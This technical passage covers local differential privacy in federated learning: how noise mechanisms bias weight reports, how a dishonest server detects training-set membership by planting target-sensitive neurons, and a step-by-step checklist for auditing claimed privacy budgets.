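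With two groups of equal size at ε = 1, a weight w measured from the centre gives an average report of 0.46w, as long as w is within r/2 of the centre. The server can correct for this by dividing by 0.46. The corrected report then has a typical error of about 1.01r for a weight at the centre, less than half the 2.16r of the one-bit report, so the attack would need fewer reports than before. Beyond r/2 the groups no longer change with the weight, so the server cannot tell one value from another. This hides some information from an attacker, but the aggregator loses it too. At ε = 5, the reports for a weight at the end of its range would average about 0.49r.

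In the experiments, 100 clients trained with ε = 5 per weight per round. Accuracy was 96.2% on MNIST (97.9% without noise) and 64.2% on CIFAR-10 after 20 rounds (69.5% without noise). Without anonymity, the total for the CIFAR-10 network over all weights and rounds is ε = 217 million.

The comparison mechanism, generalised randomised response, reached only 10% to 20% accuracy on MNIST. It is a weak baseline here because, with 1,501 levels at ε = 5, it reports the true level only 9% of the time and otherwise picks another at random. Varun and colleagues did not compare accuracy with the one-bit report they attack. Sun and colleagues had reached 96.34% with that report on MNIST, also with 100 clients and ε = 5, but on a different network. So there is no evidence that the staircase version is either safer or more accurate at the same ε.

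### Membership tests with a dishonest server

A server can also attack by altering the model it sends out. Nguyen and colleagues tested this in 2023 with a game that they played 10,000 times:

1. A coin toss decides whether the server's target image comes from the client's training batch or from elsewhere.
2. The server sends the client a model in which it has trained one neuron to respond to noisy copies of the target and to nothing else.
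3. The client randomises the features of its images, computes a gradient from them and returns it.
4. The server guesses that the target was in the batch if the gradient of its neuron is not zero.

Without noise, the server was right nearly every time. Nguyen and colleagues then protected the features with BitRand on CelebA (faces), ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The second column of the table gives the highest rate any attack could reach if the stated ε were correct.

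| Stated ε | Highest possible success | Success of the attack | Accuracy of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 73% to 88% | Not stated | Severely damaged |
| 3 to 4 | 95% to 98% | At least 58% to 67%, depending on the dataset | Reduced |
| 5 and above | 99.3% or more | At least 77% | Acceptable |
| 9 and above | 99.99% or more | About 99% | Acceptable |

The limit in the second column comes from *Theoretically Unmasking Inference Attacks Against LDP-Protected Clients in Federated Vision Models*, which proves that the attacker's advantage is at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). The attacker's success rate is therefore at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1), which is also the probability of a true answer in Warner's survey method.

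That paper, from 2025, also tested BitRand alongside generalised randomised response, RAPPOR and dBitFlipPM, a bit-flipping scheme by Ding and colleagues. Instead of training a neuron, the server sets the weights of two fully connected layers directly, so that one neuron responds only when the input is very close to the target. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this attack was right nearly every time once ε approached 6. Reducing its success rate below 80% on CIFAR-10 with BitRand lowered the model's accuracy by at least 20%.

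A second attack used the attention layers of vision transformers, networks that process an image as a set of patches. Its success rate approached 100% at ε = 3, where the model's accuracy had already dropped considerably. A true ε of 3 limits the success rate to 95.3%, so a higher rate would mean the server learned more than the stated ε permits. One possible explanation is that noise is added to each patch separately, so ε covers a single patch rather than the whole image.

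BitRand's stated ε also understates its privacy loss, as the bit-by-bit calculation earlier showed. The results therefore don't measure how well a correct ε of 3 or 5 protects a record, but they show that membership was easy to detect at the settings where these models stayed useful.

All these tests added noise to data features and then had clients send exact gradients, so they are indirect evidence about noisy parameters. Nguyen and colleagues found that the altered weights had nearly the same distribution as ordinary ones, so a client can't rely on spotting them, whether it adds noise to features or to parameters. A client that clips its finished update and adds noise has the same guarantee whatever weights it started from, if it checks the mechanism and ε itself. According to Nguyen and colleagues, clients usually leave both to the server.

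They also warn that a server could average noisy gradients over many rounds to cancel the noise. Suppose, for example, that the server must decide which of two known parameter vectors a client holds, and the two are as far apart as clipping allows. With Gaussian noise calibrated to ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the best possible test is right 55% of the time after one release and 83% after 50.

### A checklist

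A sender or recipient can check a claimed guarantee in the following order. An error in an early step usually makes the later figures meaningless.

1. Write down the unit of protection, meaning the two inputs that the recipient must not be able to tell apart. If they are datasets that differ in one record, look for noise during training or a proof that follows the record through every step.
2. Ask whether any bound would change if the private data changed. This covers r, C, each layer's range and any rescaling factors. A bound is safe if it comes from public data, earlier noisy releases or a private estimate whose budget is part of the total.
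3. Recalculate the sensitivity that the mechanism needs. For the 650-parameter head with r = 0.1, this is 130 for Laplace noise and 5.10 for Gaussian noise. A one-bit report needs the width of one parameter's range, 0.2, and a budget of ε/m per bit.
4. For Gaussian noise, put σ into Balle and Wang's exact condition. At δ = 10⁻⁵, σ must be at least 3.73 times the sensitivity for ε = 1 and 0.50 times for ε = 10. Papers that use the classical rule at large ε fail here.
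5. Add up the budget over all parameters, layers and rounds. Include any copy that a client sent again with fresh noise after a failed upload, and any choice between several models that used private data. If the total relies on shuffling, find out who does the shuffling and how many honest clients take part.
6. Check the number format and the source of randomness. Ordinary floating-point noise can leak through its last digits, which integer noise on a public grid avoids. Training code also often fixes the random seed so that others can reproduce a run, and a recipient who knows the seed can regenerate the noise and subtract it.
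7. List everything in the file or message and mark what has no noise. Likely items are running statistics, quantisation scales, the positions of pruned weights and the optimiser's stored averages of past gradients. In federated averaging, clients often send their number of records as well, so that the server can weight them.
8. Attack the release. Run the real code thousands of times on two vectors as far apart as the bounds allow, and have a program guess which one went in. With δ = 0 and ε = 1, it can be right at most 73.1% of the time in the long run. If the head has ε = 1 per weight, a majority vote over its 650 bits is right practically every time, which exposes the per-weight budget at once. The test can't measure a large ε, because even 10,000 correct guesses out of 10,000 show only that ε is at least about 8. A low score may also mean that the attack was weak, so it can't replace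 the first seven checks.
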